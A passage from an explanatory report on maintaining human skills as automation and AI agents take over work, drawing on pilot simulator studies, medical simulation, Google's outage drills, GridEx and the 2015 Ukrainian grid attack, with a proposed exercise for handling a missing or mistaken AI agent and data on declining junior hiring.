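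Even a simulator's behaviour doesn't always have to match the real aircraft exactly. Engineers normally build a flight simulator's model from measurements of the real aircraft, but measurements from a full stall can be hard to get. *Evaluation of Stall Models for Training* concludes that a model built from computer calculations, wind-tunnel data and expert opinion looks like a feasible substitute. A pilot learning to recognise a stall probably needs accurate warning signs and control responses more than an exact match to one type of aircraft.

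Pilots interviewed for *Findings from interviews with pilots on spatial disorientation* made a similar distinction about illusions that make people misjudge which way they are moving. One said that a simulated illusion helps if what the pilot sees matches what she feels, even if the scenario is unrealistic. Another estimated that simulators succeed only 10% to 15% of the time in recreating a bodily illusion well enough for pilots to recognise it later. These opinions come from only a few people, but they suggest that giving pilots a wrong cue can be worse than giving them a simple one.

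An experiment on stalls gives stronger evidence that the decision a person faces matters separately from the equipment. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle. To recover, the pilot has to lower the nose, even though the aircraft may already be losing height. In *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) put 20 airline pilots through the same stall twice in the same simulator. One time, the pilots knew it was coming. The other time, they believed that the stall exercises were over and a study of illusions had begun, and the stall started while they were looking away from the instruments to rate how sick they felt. Half of the pilots had the surprise stall first.

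| Step in the recovery | Expected stall | Surprise stall |
|---|---|---|
| Switched off automatic thrust early | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Began by lowering the nose, without a strong correction to roll or rudder | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Kept the nose low enough to avoid late or repeated stall warnings | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Used the trim to help lower the nose | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

No pilot met more of these criteria when surprised than when expecting the stall. Pilots took 4.1 seconds to react when surprised and 2.0 when expecting the stall, though part of the delay came from looking away. They had practised the recovery just before these tests, so forgetting can't explain the difference. Surprise probably made the recovery harder because the pilots first had to realise they were in a stall. One pilot said he had a different "mental image" of what was about to happen and had to switch.

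The table may make the results look worse than they were. Every pilot recovered, and on average they lost only 186 feet more height in the surprise stall than in the one they expected. Some pilots missed a criterion because they lowered the nose and corrected the roll at the same time. Many also missed steps in the expected stall, which Landman and colleagues take as a sign that the practice was too short to make them proficient. With more thorough training, surprise might have affected them less.

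### Simulation in medicine and the need for refreshers

The best-known evidence for simulators comes from medicine. In 2011 McGaghie and colleagues combined 14 studies that compared ordinary clinical training with simulation-based deliberate practice, in which learners practise a defined skill, get feedback and try again. Simulation-based practice correlated with better performance (r = 0.71, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 0.76). If the groups were equal in size, this would correspond to a difference of about two standard deviations, which would put the average simulator-trained learner ahead of about 98% of those trained the ordinary way.

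That effect is very large, but not all of it comes from the simulator. In ordinary clinical training, how often a junior doctor inserts a particular tube depends on which patients arrive, and a busy senior colleague may have little time to comment. Deliberate practice changes the number of attempts and the quality of the feedback as well as the setting. Where the final test was also on a simulator, those who had trained on one already knew the equipment. A company that buys a simulator but leaves people to use it without structured practice and feedback shouldn't expect a similar result.

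A test soon after training also can't show how long the skill lasts. If gains in accuracy kept halving every six and a half months, in line with the average in the Psychological Bulletin synthesis, an operator who trained once a year would have about 28% of them left just before her next session. She would have about 53% left if she trained every six months and 73% if she trained every three. Experienced operators would probably keep more, and their refreshers can be shorter than the original course because relearning is usually quick.

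Regular simulator sessions alone don't keep every airline pilot's skills up to standard. The long-haul captains tested by Haslbeck and colleagues had four simulator events a year, but some still fell outside the licensing limits for a skill they rarely used in the air. More manual flying in those sessions might have helped, though the study can't show that. For skills that are seldom used but needed urgently, an employer could start with refreshers every three to six months, then adjust the interval for each person after testing them unaided.

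### Drills that give the answer away

People have complained for decades that simulator training is too predictable. A 1990 article from the nonprofit Flight Safety Foundation argued that instructors preprogrammed sessions so that everyone knew what to expect, while most accidents involved unpredictable combinations of events.

In an experiment published in 2013, Casner and two colleagues gave 18 working Boeing 747 pilots emergencies in a realistic simulator, first in the form the pilots knew from training. According to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a release from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, all 18 responded correctly. When the researchers then presented the same emergencies in ways the pilots hadn't met before, the pilots frequently struggled or made critical errors.

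Geven, one of the researchers, blames training that leaves out recognising the problem. If an instructor announces an engine failure, the pilot practises responding to it but not recognising it from a swinging nose and a few odd readings, so she can pass every check without ever having recognised a failure herself. Landman and colleagues note as a weakness of the experiment that Casner's team did not report checking whether the pilots were surprised. Some of the unfamiliar versions may also have been harder. Landman's own experiment removes much of that doubt because it used the same stall both times.

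Rehearsed drills still have value. According to another article from the Flight Safety Foundation, pilots routinely practise engine failures, fires and loss of cabin pressure, while recent accidents have tended to involve highly unusual events. This may be partly because the practice works. If crews now handle engine failures well, those failures will seldom lead to accidents, and the accidents that remain will be unusual ones. An airline that replaced its standard drills with surprise scenarios could bring back accidents caused by familiar emergencies.

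Adding more failures to simulator training won't cover everything. In *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, a review funded by the FAA, Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022) argue that advanced aircraft can get into too many different states for anyone to write a procedure for each. They also expect surprises to become rarer and more individual as automation improves. On that view, pilots need practice at solving unfamiliar problems as well as a stock of correct responses.

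### Varied practice and a new problem

One experiment suggests that fairly small changes to a session can help with this. All 20 airline pilots in the experiment practised engine failures and a rudder failure in a simulated light twin-engine aircraft, over 14 short runs that took about half an hour in total. When one engine fails, the working one pulls the aircraft to the side, and at low speed the pilot may not be able to hold it straight.

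Ten pilots knew before each run what would fail and how to respond, and mostly repeated identical runs. The first time the other ten met each block of runs, they knew only that something would go wrong, and they learned the cause and the remedy afterwards. For this second group, the researchers also varied the wind, the timing and which side failed, and mixed the types of failure. These pilots were slower to identify some of the problems during practice.

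In the main test, all the pilots took off from an unfamiliar airport with a short runway. The right engine gradually lost power, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. Nine of the ten pilots whose practice had been varied landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten whose practice had been predictable. Four of the pilots in the predictable group lost control in the air. Some of them added power when the aircraft began to roll, which made the roll worse. They had repeated the correct responses many times but seem to have understood less well how speed and uneven power affect control.

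Both groups used the same simulator, so the equipment can't explain the result. The two groups also did about equally well on an unrelated surprise, in which the displayed airspeed slowly became wrong. Varied practice apparently taught the pilots something about uneven power rather than how to handle surprises in general. Similarly, an engineer who had practised many versions of a payment fault might cope with a new one but be no better prepared for a leak of customer data.

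The experiment was small, and it tested the pilots soon after practice, so it doesn't show whether the advantage lasts for months. The pilots also hadn't trained to proficiency. It might be sensible to teach the response in a predictable form first, until people can do it reliably, and then vary when the event happens, what it looks like and what else is going on.

### Air France 447 and stall training

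On 1 June 2009, Air France Flight 447 was cruising over the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice briefly blocked its airspeed sensors, and the autopilot and automatic thrust switched off. *Startle Reflex*, a safety reference page, explains that the pilot at the controls needed only to hold the nose where it was. Instead he pulled it up, to 11 degrees within ten seconds according to the Flight Safety Foundation. The aircraft stalled, the crew did not recover it, and all 228 people aboard died.

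Haslbeck and colleagues cite the crash as a prominent example of poor manual flying skill. The French investigators thought startle played a large part. They thought the shock of losing the autopilot could explain the pilot's excessive inputs, but they saw problems beyond his first reaction, such as the other pilot's failure to take control promptly. They also reported that the copilots had not been trained to fly by hand at high altitude or to use the procedure for unreliable airspeed at that height. If so, part of the problem was never-skilling, which refresher practice on ordinary approaches would not have fixed.

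Accident statistics don't separate these causes either. Leonidov counts 73 cases of loss of control in airline jets from 2010 to 2024 and finds that manual skill was a factor in 41 (56%). But his category includes slow recognition and wrong control inputs as well as poor flying, so it could include a skilled pilot who was startled.

Flight 447 was also one of several accidents that led to later changes. Earlier in 2009, the crew of Colgan Air Flight 3407 pulled back on the controls in an unexpected stall near Buffalo, New York, as *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity on pilot trainees* recounts. Before these crashes, pilots usually trained only for the approach to a stall. In a Flight Safety Foundation article, a training specialist named Kolisch calls this exercise "choreography", a scripted manoeuvre in an unrealistic setting.

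The recommended response to a stall also changed. *Rebuilding Stall Defenses*, an article available from the FAA, reports that specialists now want pilots to push forward at the first sign of a stall, which contradicts a technique instructors had taught for decades. Older training put more emphasis on losing as little height as possible, which gives pilots a reason to keep the nose up. Some long-serving pilots therefore had a well-practised habit to unlearn, and more practice of the old technique would have made them worse.

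American airline pilots had to train in recovering from full stalls by early 2019, nearly always in simulators. Leonidov reports that since the same year pilots have also had to train in preventing and recovering from upsets, meaning dangerous flight attitudes or speeds, both when they qualify on a new type of aircraft and in later refreshers. Instructors also address the instinct to pull back on the controls. Kolisch describes telling pilots in the simulator that they will do this, and then showing them how to recover.

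It is less clear how reliably pilots apply the new response. In one scenario in *Evaluation of Stall Models for Training*, fewer than a quarter of airline pilots strictly followed the recovery procedure they had been briefed on. Fewer than half held the nose-down input until the warning stopped. Fatal airliner stalls are so rare that it would take many years of accident records to show whether the training has made a difference.

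Some researchers have added a short routine for the first seconds of any surprise. Field, Boland and colleagues developed one for the European regulator with the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR and the airline KLM (*Startle Effect Management*, 2018). The Flight Safety Foundation describes another, in which the crew call out four steps: put the nose on the horizon, set power to 80%, level the wings and then analyse what is wrong. Such routines are attractive because pilots can start them before they understand the problem. A software team could similarly stop all new changes and restore the last version known to work before looking for the cause.

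### Simulating an AI that is wrong

An engineer whose AI reviewer has made a mistake may see a well-written explanation of why the change is safe, whereas a pilot with a blocked sensor can at least see that the readings disagree. The engineer's simulator training therefore has to include convincing but mistaken AI reviews as well as outages.

| Failure | What the engineer sees | What she has to practise |
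|---|---|---|
| Outage | An error message, or no reply | Reviewing and repairing code unaided |
| Plausible wrong output | A confident approval with reasons | Checking whether the reasons support the verdict |
| Silent failure | Normal approvals from a checker that has stopped checking something | Noticing that the checker has changed |

The outage is the easiest scenario to build, since the instructor only has to switch the AI off. It tests how well the engineer performs without the AI, but the failure is obvious at once, so she gets no practice in recognising one.

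An exercise on plausible wrong output could have the AI reviewer approve a change that will charge some customers twice. The approval names the right files and mentions a test that passed, but the test covered payments in dollars and the fault affects only payments in euros. To catch the fault, the engineer has to ask what the test covered. If the approvals in the exercise were obviously absurd, she would learn to catch mistakes that the real reviewer doesn't make. The team's record of the AI's past mistakes is probably the best source of cases.

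Most of the AI reviewer's verdicts should be right, and some of its warnings should be false alarms. Suppose a session has 20 changes, five of them faulty, and the reviewer catches two of the faulty changes but wrongly flags two of the 15 sound ones. An engineer who copies its verdicts will catch only two faults. An engineer who has learned that the AI is always wrong in exercises, and so rejects every change, will catch all five faults but also block all 15 sound changes. Counting missed faults and wrongly blocked changes will reveal either habit.

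Silent failure is the hardest to stage because there may be no single wrong answer to find. After an update, for example, the AI reviewer might stop reading the files that set payment limits but still approve changes as usual. The clue might be that reviews take three seconds instead of forty, or that no comments have appeared on those files for a week. The pilots whom Casner and colleagues gave unannounced instrument faults nearly always noticed the odd readings. A silent AI failure is difficult even to notice unless the engineer knows what normal reviews look like, so the exercise should include records of past reviews for her to compare.

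A copy of the codebase, invented customer data, and the usual logs and review comments would probably be enough for the simulator, without recreating her office, as long as nothing in the exercise can reach real customers. The simulator also has to stay current. Applicants can qualify on a reactor simulator only if it models the latest load of fuel, and an AI supplier may change its model more often than a plant refuels. After each update, the team should add the AI's new mistakes to the exercises and drop those it no longer makes. AI could generate some of these cases, but someone would have to check that they resemble real failures.

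The engineer will still know that she is in an exercise, but her employer can keep the type of failure secret, vary when it starts, and sometimes run a session in which nothing fails. It can also combine failures, for example by having the backup reviewer make mistakes during an outage. She will probably score lower than in a scripted outage, like the pilots who were slower during varied practice, but her manager shouldn't go back to scripted outages for that reason.

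## Drills, wargames and other team exercises

An engineer who does well in a simulator may still fail to restore payments during a serious outage, because the work takes more than one person. Somebody has to take charge, somebody has to talk to the bank, and somebody has to decide which of thirty waiting changes comes first. If agents usually handle the first hour of an incident, people lose practice at working together as well as at finding faults. Team exercises provide some of that practice. They can also reveal that nobody has the password, the phone number or the authority to act, which a test of one person's skill would miss.

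| Form | What participants do | What it trains | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion around a table (tabletop exercise) | Talk through who would do what | Roles, priorities and knowledge of the plan | Doing the work |
| Wargame | Make moves against people who play an opponent and react | Anticipating others and changing a plan | Most of the hands-on repair |
| Technical exercise on a copy of the system | Find and repair faults with the usual tools | Diagnosis and repair as a team | Whatever differs between the copy and the real system |
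| Live drill | Keep working while part of a real service is off | The whole response, including forgotten dependencies | Failures too harmful to cause on purpose |

Suppose the engineer's team wants to prepare for another day without its checking service. In a tabletop exercise, she might say she would read the payment change herself. Working on a copy of the system, she might find she can't follow the change. In a live drill, she might follow it but find that only the agent has permission to release code.

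A wargame seems more relevant to an outage that somebody could exploit, such as a fraudster who notices that nobody is checking changes, than to one with no opponent. It could also suit a faulty agent that is still running. If the engineer undoes one of the agent's changes and the agent restores it, the agent is acting something like an opponent, though without hostile intent. A colleague could play the agent and choose its next action after seeing the engineer's.

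### Role-played outages

Google's site reliability engineers, who keep its services running, rehearse outages in a game they call Wheel of Misfortune. Google's *Accelerating SREs to On-Call and Beyond* describes it as ideally weekly. A game master picks two people to be on call and announces an alert. The two say what they would check or change, and the game master tells them what happens, such as how a graph would look. If they need another team, the game master plays that team. They have 30 to 60 minutes to find the cause while their colleagues watch.

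The scenario may be an old outage that happened before newcomers joined and that veterans have forgotten, or a possible failure in a feature that hasn't launched yet, so no player has an advantage. The game master can steer players away from a wrong explanation or add pressure by announcing that the company is losing money.

A ten-person team that played for an hour every week would spend 520 person-hours a year, and each person would be on call in the game about ten times. That is a lot of practice at deciding what to check next, a step an agent now often takes first. But the players only describe what they would do, so someone who correctly says she would search the payment logs may have forgotten how to write the search.

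The British government adapted the game for a platform that hosts public services. In the Government Digital Service's *Wheel of Misfortune* (2021), the technical lead lists ways the platform could fail, how to fix each failure, and how each would affect the public and the departments that run services on it. The team then uses those effects to decide which failures to rehearse first. A company that relies on agents could make the same list, starting with the jobs that only an agent has done this year.

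Google also runs a technical exercise in which engineers slowly disable parts of a search cluster, a group of machines that answers searches. Before each step, everyone predicts how the system will react and explains why, and then the group watches what happens. Google does this every quarter and regularly finds new bugs, because systems don't always degrade as gracefully as their engineers expect. The predictions would be especially useful where agents have been changing the code, since a wrong prediction shows an engineer where her knowledge is out of date.

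A Google class goes further by asking students to take over a service in an imagined scenario where its entire staff has disappeared on a cruise. They trace a user's request through the system, look for other routes into it, and draw a diagram as they go. Each student then does the same for a system she will look after and presents the diagram to a senior colleague, who corrects it and often learns something too. Engineers who inherit a system written by AI agents are in a similar position, except that perhaps no person ever understood all of it.

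Google says no amount of role play or other hypothetical exercise will fully prepare someone to be on call, and it has newcomers follow real incidents alongside an experienced colleague before they take responsibility. If agents resolve nearly all incidents, newcomers will have few real ones to follow and will have to learn more from exercises than Google intended.

### Switching off real systems

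According to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*, Google's reliability engineers started Disaster Recovery Testing (DiRT) in 2006, a programme in which they deliberately cause failures. Krishnan's *Weathering the Unexpected* (2012) describes it as an annual event that lasts several days and involves hundreds of staff. The organisers break live systems. They also bar some experts and leaders from taking part, to see whether everyone else can manage without them.

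In one drill, the organisers simulated an earthquake near the company's headquarters by taking down a data centre and then disconnecting the headquarters. Some teams had moved their services from the data centre to their own workstations, which then went offline too. Staff in other offices had the skill to take over, but redirecting the alerts to them required a system that was down. The system for approving internal requests switched over successfully, but nobody could approve anything because all the approvers were at the disconnected headquarters.

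Practicing debugging would not have solved any of these problems. A company that depends on agents could easily have similar ones. For example, its emergency instructions might be readable only through an AI assistant, or its engineers might need an agent's approval to switch that agent off.

Google's drills also produced a simple measure of improvement. In the first drill, one person found the emergency communications plan and joined the right conference call. In the next, more than 100 did, and the organisers learned that the line held only 40. This count is better evidence than a participant's opinion, but it measures a much easier task than repairing a payment system.

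Krishnan acknowledges that the drills have caused accidental outages and sometimes lost the company money. To limit the damage, engineers from several teams review each test beforehand and write a plan for reversing it. Staff in a command centre monitor all the tests and can stop any of them. If a team already knows that its service would not survive a test, Google records a failure without causing the outage, but a team can pass only by taking the test.

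Google started with small tests that caused no disruption, even though some weren't very useful, and made them harder as more teams joined. An employer could begin in the same way by switching off the AI reviewer for one team on a quiet morning, with someone ready to turn it back on. A hospital could practise working without electronic records by having one ward write its notes on paper for two hours. A nurse outside the drill would keep the electronic record open and step in if anyone missed an allergy. Patients would face much less risk than in a full shutdown, and the ward would still find out whether it had the right forms.

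### GridEx and other industry exercises

Some failures affect many organisations at once, so their staff need to practise together. The North American power industry does this every two years in GridEx, which the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) runs through its information-sharing centre. More than 370 organisations took part in November 2025, up from over 250 in 2023, partly because the organisers had added easier ways to join (SecurityWeek, 2025). For two days, participants tested their own emergency plans against a shared scenario of cyber and physical threats. A tabletop exercise followed on the third day (American Public Power Association, 2025).

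Small utilities can use a cut-down version of GridEx. MRO's *GridEx VIII* describes a package with two short scenarios and a list of ready-made events, known as injects. Planners choose the injects that fit their own system. There are also slides with notes for anyone who only has time for a discussion.

NERC published its findings in March 2026. The recommendations reprinted in ThreatBeat's *Energy under threat, NERC says* mostly concern organisations rather than individual operators. One is that the grid's regional coordinators and the industry's council of executives should improve how they communicate, so they can still work together in a large emergency.

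This is a sensible use of an exercise held every two years, but two years is far too long a gap to keep an individual's skills fresh. Some of the people who took part in 2025 will also have changed jobs by 2027. Organisations therefore need to write down what they learned, fix the problems they found, and practise individual skills separately.

Other exercises focus on technical work. A cyber range is a copy of a computer network on which defenders can practise without endangering the real one. According to Idaho National Laboratory, some participants in Liberty Eclipse, an exercise for American utilities, join teams that hunt for intruders and adjust their tools, and the organisers collect data to help utilities evaluate their performance.

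The published summaries of large exercises in 2025 and 2026 cover attacks and lost infrastructure at length but say very little about AI that fails. SIFMA's *Cybersecurity Exercise* (2026) reports that the hardest part of Quantum Dawn VIII, the finance industry's exercise, was a cut undersea cable. According to AWS, Cyber Fortress 2025, an exercise in defending energy supplies, did include AI, but as a tool that forecast demand for the defenders. Losing a cable is similar to losing an AI supplier, in that many firms may depend on the same one without realising it, but AI can also fail by giving confident wrong advice.

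### Restoring power by hand in Ukraine

On December 23, 2015, a cyberattack cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian distribution companies. The attackers also damaged the software that operators normally used to restore power remotely, so crews drove to the substations, switched them to manual mode and closed the circuit breakers by hand. SANS's *Confirmation of a Coordinated Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* puts the time to restore service at three to six hours.

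At one of the companies, the attack disconnected 30 substations at about 3:35 p.m., and all of its customers had power again by 6:56 p.m. But the companies were still running their networks under constraints, according to a US government report issued two months later and cited in SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016).

In this real case, a skill reserve worked, but it also depended on equipment. E&E News reports that the substations still had manual controls from the Soviet era and that the crews knew where to go and which breakers to look for. The companies had added automation, and remote control of the breakers was part of what made them attractive targets, but they had kept a way to work without it.

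The case offers less evidence about how to train people. The accounts credit the crews' quick work and the old equipment, but they don't show whether the crews had rehearsed for a day like this or simply did such work often. After the attack, SANS and E-ISAC called for exercises with varied scenarios, because the next attackers may change their methods to defeat the defenders' plans. The chance that attackers will adapt is also the best argument for including an opponent who reacts.

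It is unclear how far other utilities could do the same. SANS cautions that companies more reliant on automation may be unable to restore large parts of their networks by hand. Marty Edwards, a US government specialist in industrial control systems, told E&E News that manual control is easier when staff are in one small region than when they are scattered across several states. Cris Thomas, a strategist at a security company, said that pursuing manual operation at the expense of better digital defences was "a step backward".

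Both concerns are reasonable, and neither rules out keeping manual controls where a long failure would do the most harm. For software engineers, the equivalent of the Soviet-era controls is a way to read logs, release code and restore an older version without going through an agent. Without this, engineers could not take over if the agent failed.

### Enjoyment, confidence and performance

Participants usually speak well of team exercises. CISA's *Cyber Storm VIII After-Action Report* (2022) records that participants in that year's four-day American exercise said they had learned things relevant to real incidents. A systems analyst at a Florida utility told the American Public Power Association that the Liberty Eclipse exercise had improved his knowledge and skills. An American energy official quoted by Utility Dive said that exercises like GridEx build "muscle memory".

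These people may be right, but none of their statements measures what anyone could do before and after the exercise. Participants can judge whether a scenario felt realistic, and they can reliably report problems such as a missing phone number. They are less reliable judges of their own ability, like the pilots who overrated their manual flying.

Some exercises openly aim to build confidence, which is a separate outcome. dastergon's *Wheel of Misfortune*, an open-source version of the outage game, is meant to make on-call engineers more confident. Confidence can help a newcomer speak up or act promptly, but if she becomes more confident without becoming more capable, she may wait too long to ask for help.

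The medical simulation studies and the experiment on varied practice give better evidence of learning, but their participants practiced a defined skill many times. A team that holds one exercise a year, in which two people do most of the talking, can't assume similar gains.

The case for wargames as training is weaker, because a game is hard to score and winning one is poor evidence that people have become more skilled. A winning team may have played well or met a poor opponent, and the umpire's rulings can decide the result. Two teams that play the same game soon face different problems, so an employer learns little by comparing them. A wargame can still help a team discover a weakness nobody had considered, since the weakness is real however the team found it.

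An employer can get better evidence of whether teams learn from an exercise fairly cheaply. Half of its teams would face fault A before the exercise and fault B, of similar difficulty, afterwards. The other half would face them in the reverse order, so that an easier fault wouldn't look like learning. Someone who didn't know which test came first would score the teams from recordings. Some teams should take both tests before their exercise, because people often do better on a second test anyway.

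The same approach could show how much a debrief adds. After a first scenario, some teams would discuss it for 45 minutes while others spent that time on another scenario. If the second group did better on a later test, the company should probably move some of its debrief time to extra scenarios.

### A half-day exercise with a missing agent and a wrong one

Suppose an online shop uses AI agents for first-line incident response. When an alert sounds, an agent reads the logs, names a cause and applies a routine fix. It calls a person only if the fix fails. The shop wants to know whether its staff could do this work, and whether they would notice if the agent made a mistake.

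The organisers begin with a measurable objective. The team should give customer support accurate information for customers within 15 minutes of the first alert, and restore card payments within 45 minutes without charging anybody twice.

The four players are an incident lead, two engineers and someone who handles communications. The exercise partly tests whether the team agrees on these roles in advance, because Google's *Incident Response* includes a clear line of command and defined roles among its basic principles. A game master runs the events and plays everyone outside the team, and two observers keep time and take notes. The team works with its usual tools on an isolated copy of the system. Other staff cover real incidents, and everybody knows a phrase that means an incident is real.

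| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 9:00 | Briefing. Each player privately predicts how long a repair will take and what will cause the most delay. |
| 9:20 | Round one: the agent is unavailable. |
| 10:20 | Short debrief. |
| 10:45 | Break. |
| 11:00 | Round two: the agent is available but wrong. |
| 12:00 | Full debrief. |
| 12:45 | The team chooses what to fix, with a name and a date for each item. |
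| 13:00 | End. |

In round one, payments through one bank start to fail and the agent doesn't answer. Someone changed a setting the previous evening, and the shop is now sending those payments to an address the bank no longer uses. The team can work this out from the logs. After ten minutes, customer support asks what to tell people. After 25 minutes, the game master takes the more experienced engineer out of play, as Google does with its experts, and she can watch but not speak.

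In round two, payments slow down because an overnight change has made the shop wait too long for replies from one bank. The agent wrongly reports that the database is overloaded and recommends a restart, with a plausible graph. Restarting the database would resend some unfinished payments and charge those customers twice. The team can catch the mistake by noticing that payments through other banks are still fast, which wouldn't be true if the database were overloaded. The agent also warns, correctly, that refunds have stopped, so a team that ignores all its reports will miss a real problem.

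The observers record times and actions. The results below are invented.

| What the observers record | Target | Round one | Round two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody takes the lead | 5 minutes | 3 | 2 |
| Support has an accurate message | 15 minutes | 31 | 12 |
| Team identifies the true cause | 30 minutes | 26 | 41 |
| Payments work normally again | 45 minutes | 38 | 52 |
| Customers charged twice | 0 | 0 | 140 |
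| Team acts on the correct refund warning | Yes | – | Yes |

The company shouldn't add these up into one score, because a quick repair could then make up for charging 140 people twice. A team that charges anyone twice fails the round, however fast it was.

In round one, the engineers could find and repair the fault, even after losing their most experienced colleague, but nobody told support what was happening for half an hour. The team probably needs a prepared message and someone responsible for sending it, rather than more debugging practice. They had fixed the delay by round two, perhaps because of the short debrief or only because everyone had just been reminded.

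Round two is harder to interpret. The team restarted the database on the agent's advice and found the true cause later. That looks like automation bias, since the same people had diagnosed a fault unaided that morning, but the second fault may have been harder or the team may have been tired. The company could check by giving another team the second fault without the agent. If several teams take part, half should start with the round in which the agent gives wrong advice.

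The full debrief starts with the recorded timeline. The game master stops at the moment the team decided to restart the database and asks each player what she knew and what she expected to happen. The most junior person answers first, since she may not want to contradict a senior colleague. Perhaps one engineer had noticed that the other banks were fine and assumed that the agent had accounted for this. The team could then agree that before anyone acts on the agent's diagnosis, somebody must name one observation that would prove it wrong and check for it.

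The players also compare the morning's predictions with what happened. If all four expected the repair to be the slowest part and support waited 31 minutes for a message, they learn that they misjudged which part would be slowest. Krishnan stresses that a company should focus on fixing errors rather than reprimanding people for the failure of a complex system. Players who expect a reprimand will hide when they stopped checking, which is the most useful thing the debrief could uncover.

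The morning's exercise takes 28 hours of staff time, plus preparation. The company could repeat it every three months with new faults and different people in each role, starting each time by checking whether the team made the repairs it promised last time. In between, short role-played outages would give everyone more chances to practice.

A half-day exercise can't reproduce a suspension of nearly three weeks, like the one in June, but the team can plan for one in a tabletop discussion. A week has 168 hours, so having one person watch for incidents at all times would take just over four people working full time. In a team of ten, that leaves fewer than six for everything else. The discussion should settle who works nights, which projects stop, and at what point the company closes part of the service for lack of staff.

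## AI-generated practice and people who never did the task by hand

Suppose nine people on that team of ten learned to trace payment faults before agents took over the work. The tenth, a graduate who joined in the spring, never learned how. Simulators and drills can refresh her colleagues' skill, but she has to learn it from the beginning.

Routine work used to cover the cost of this kind of learning. A new engineer might spend her first year on small bugs that customers wanted fixed. She was slow, but the company got useful work for her wages while she learned how its systems tend to break. When an agent fixes the same bugs in minutes, the company has little reason to give them to her.

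If companies hire fewer graduates, it may take years for anyone to notice the effect. Suppose a company has 50 senior engineers, loses 10% of them each year, and needs eight years to turn a graduate into a senior. Five graduates must become seniors each year to keep the number steady. If the company cuts its graduate intake by a fifth today, it will still have 50 seniors in eight years, but ten years after that it will have fewer than 44. It can hire seniors from its rivals, but that doesn't increase the number in the industry as a whole. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that a smaller pool of experienced people would eventually make AI output more expensive to check, even in fields where people check it well today.

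### Surgical residents and the robot

Surgeons faced a version of this problem before generative AI. In open surgery, a resident (a doctor training in a specialty) learns by helping, and takes on larger parts of the operation as she improves. The senior surgeon needs the resident's help throughout. In robotic surgery, the senior surgeon controls the instruments from a console and can do most of the work alone, although the robot makes no decisions.

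In *Shadow Learning*, Beane (2019) compared how residents learned open and robotic surgery, using two years of observation at five sites and interviews at 13 leading teaching hospitals. Residents learned open surgery well by gradually taking on more of the work, but this approach failed in robotic surgery because they had so little to do. "Residents get ten to twenty times less practice," Beane told UC Santa Barbara.

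They also lost the chance to learn from their mistakes as the operation went on. In The Conversation's *Young doctors struggle to learn robotic surgery*, a resident explains that in open surgery you keep working after the senior surgeon takes over, but on the robot you lose control completely and can only think about what you did wrong, "like a kid sitting in the corner with a dunce cap." An AI agent that takes over a struggling engineer's repair and finishes it in seconds would leave her in much the same position.

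A minority of residents became competent anyway, through what Beane calls shadow learning. They specialised in robotic surgery early, at the expense of their general training. They rehearsed on simulators, watched recorded operations on YouTube, and operated with less supervision than they were supposed to have. Beane told the student newspaper Daily Nexus that residents had to spend four hours a year on the simulator, while the very successful ones spent perhaps 300.

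Those residents may have been more determined or more talented to begin with, so 300 hours might not work for everyone. Their methods also had drawbacks for other people. A surgeon who specialises early knows less about the rest of surgery, and patients may not want an undersupervised resident to learn on them.

The Conversation reports that very few residents learned robotic surgery effectively, yet all of them could legally perform it once they finished training. A hospital that took the qualification as proof of skill would not know that many of its new surgeons lacked that skill.

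### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

Graduates who aren't hired can't learn on the job. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, analysed American payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. They ranked occupations by AI exposure, meaning how many of their tasks a language model could help automate. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81), compared with a shortfall of 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

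Employers hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to automate tasks, while employment was flat or rising where they use it mainly to assist their own work. Graduates also face more competition for the remaining openings. Catrinescu cites figures from the job site Indeed showing that people with at least ten years' experience submitted 30% of applications for entry-level jobs in May 2026.

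Some economists think remote work is the main cause of the fall in junior hiring. A beginner who works from home takes more of a senior colleague's time to supervise and may learn more slowly, so an employer has reason to hire someone experienced instead. The effects of remote work and AI are hard to separate because both affect largely the same office jobs. In *The Broken Ladder* (2026), Lambert and Schindler studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in four countries. When they considered each factor separately, high exposure to AI and high exposure to remote work each predicted a fall of about five percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When they considered both together, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work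 not AI may be hurting young* (2026) describes research by the economist Joshua Mask that also found no consistent harm in occupations exposed to AI.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues made a similar adjustment to the payroll data, using Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work. The table shows how much lower employment growth was in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth.

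| Differences between occupations taken into account | Gap for ages 22 to 25, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Remote work | 15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 |
| All three | 8.0 |

Remote work explains little of the gap in these data, but education explains about half. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that adjusting for education may remove part of AI's effect, since AI is good at the kind of written knowledge that colleges teach. With all three adjustments, the margin of error includes a gap of zero.

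Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was about 13 points in the payroll data but only about two in a national survey, so the payroll sample may exaggerate it. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) finds that graduates from 2021 onwards were entering exposed jobs at lower rates even before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that exposed jobs had boomed during the pandemic, had only returned to their earlier position by November 2022, and later fell well below it. They still present their results as early warning signs, not as estimates of what AI has caused.

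Both causes may also contribute. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* argues that remote work broke junior jobs into separate routine tasks that a machine could then take over.

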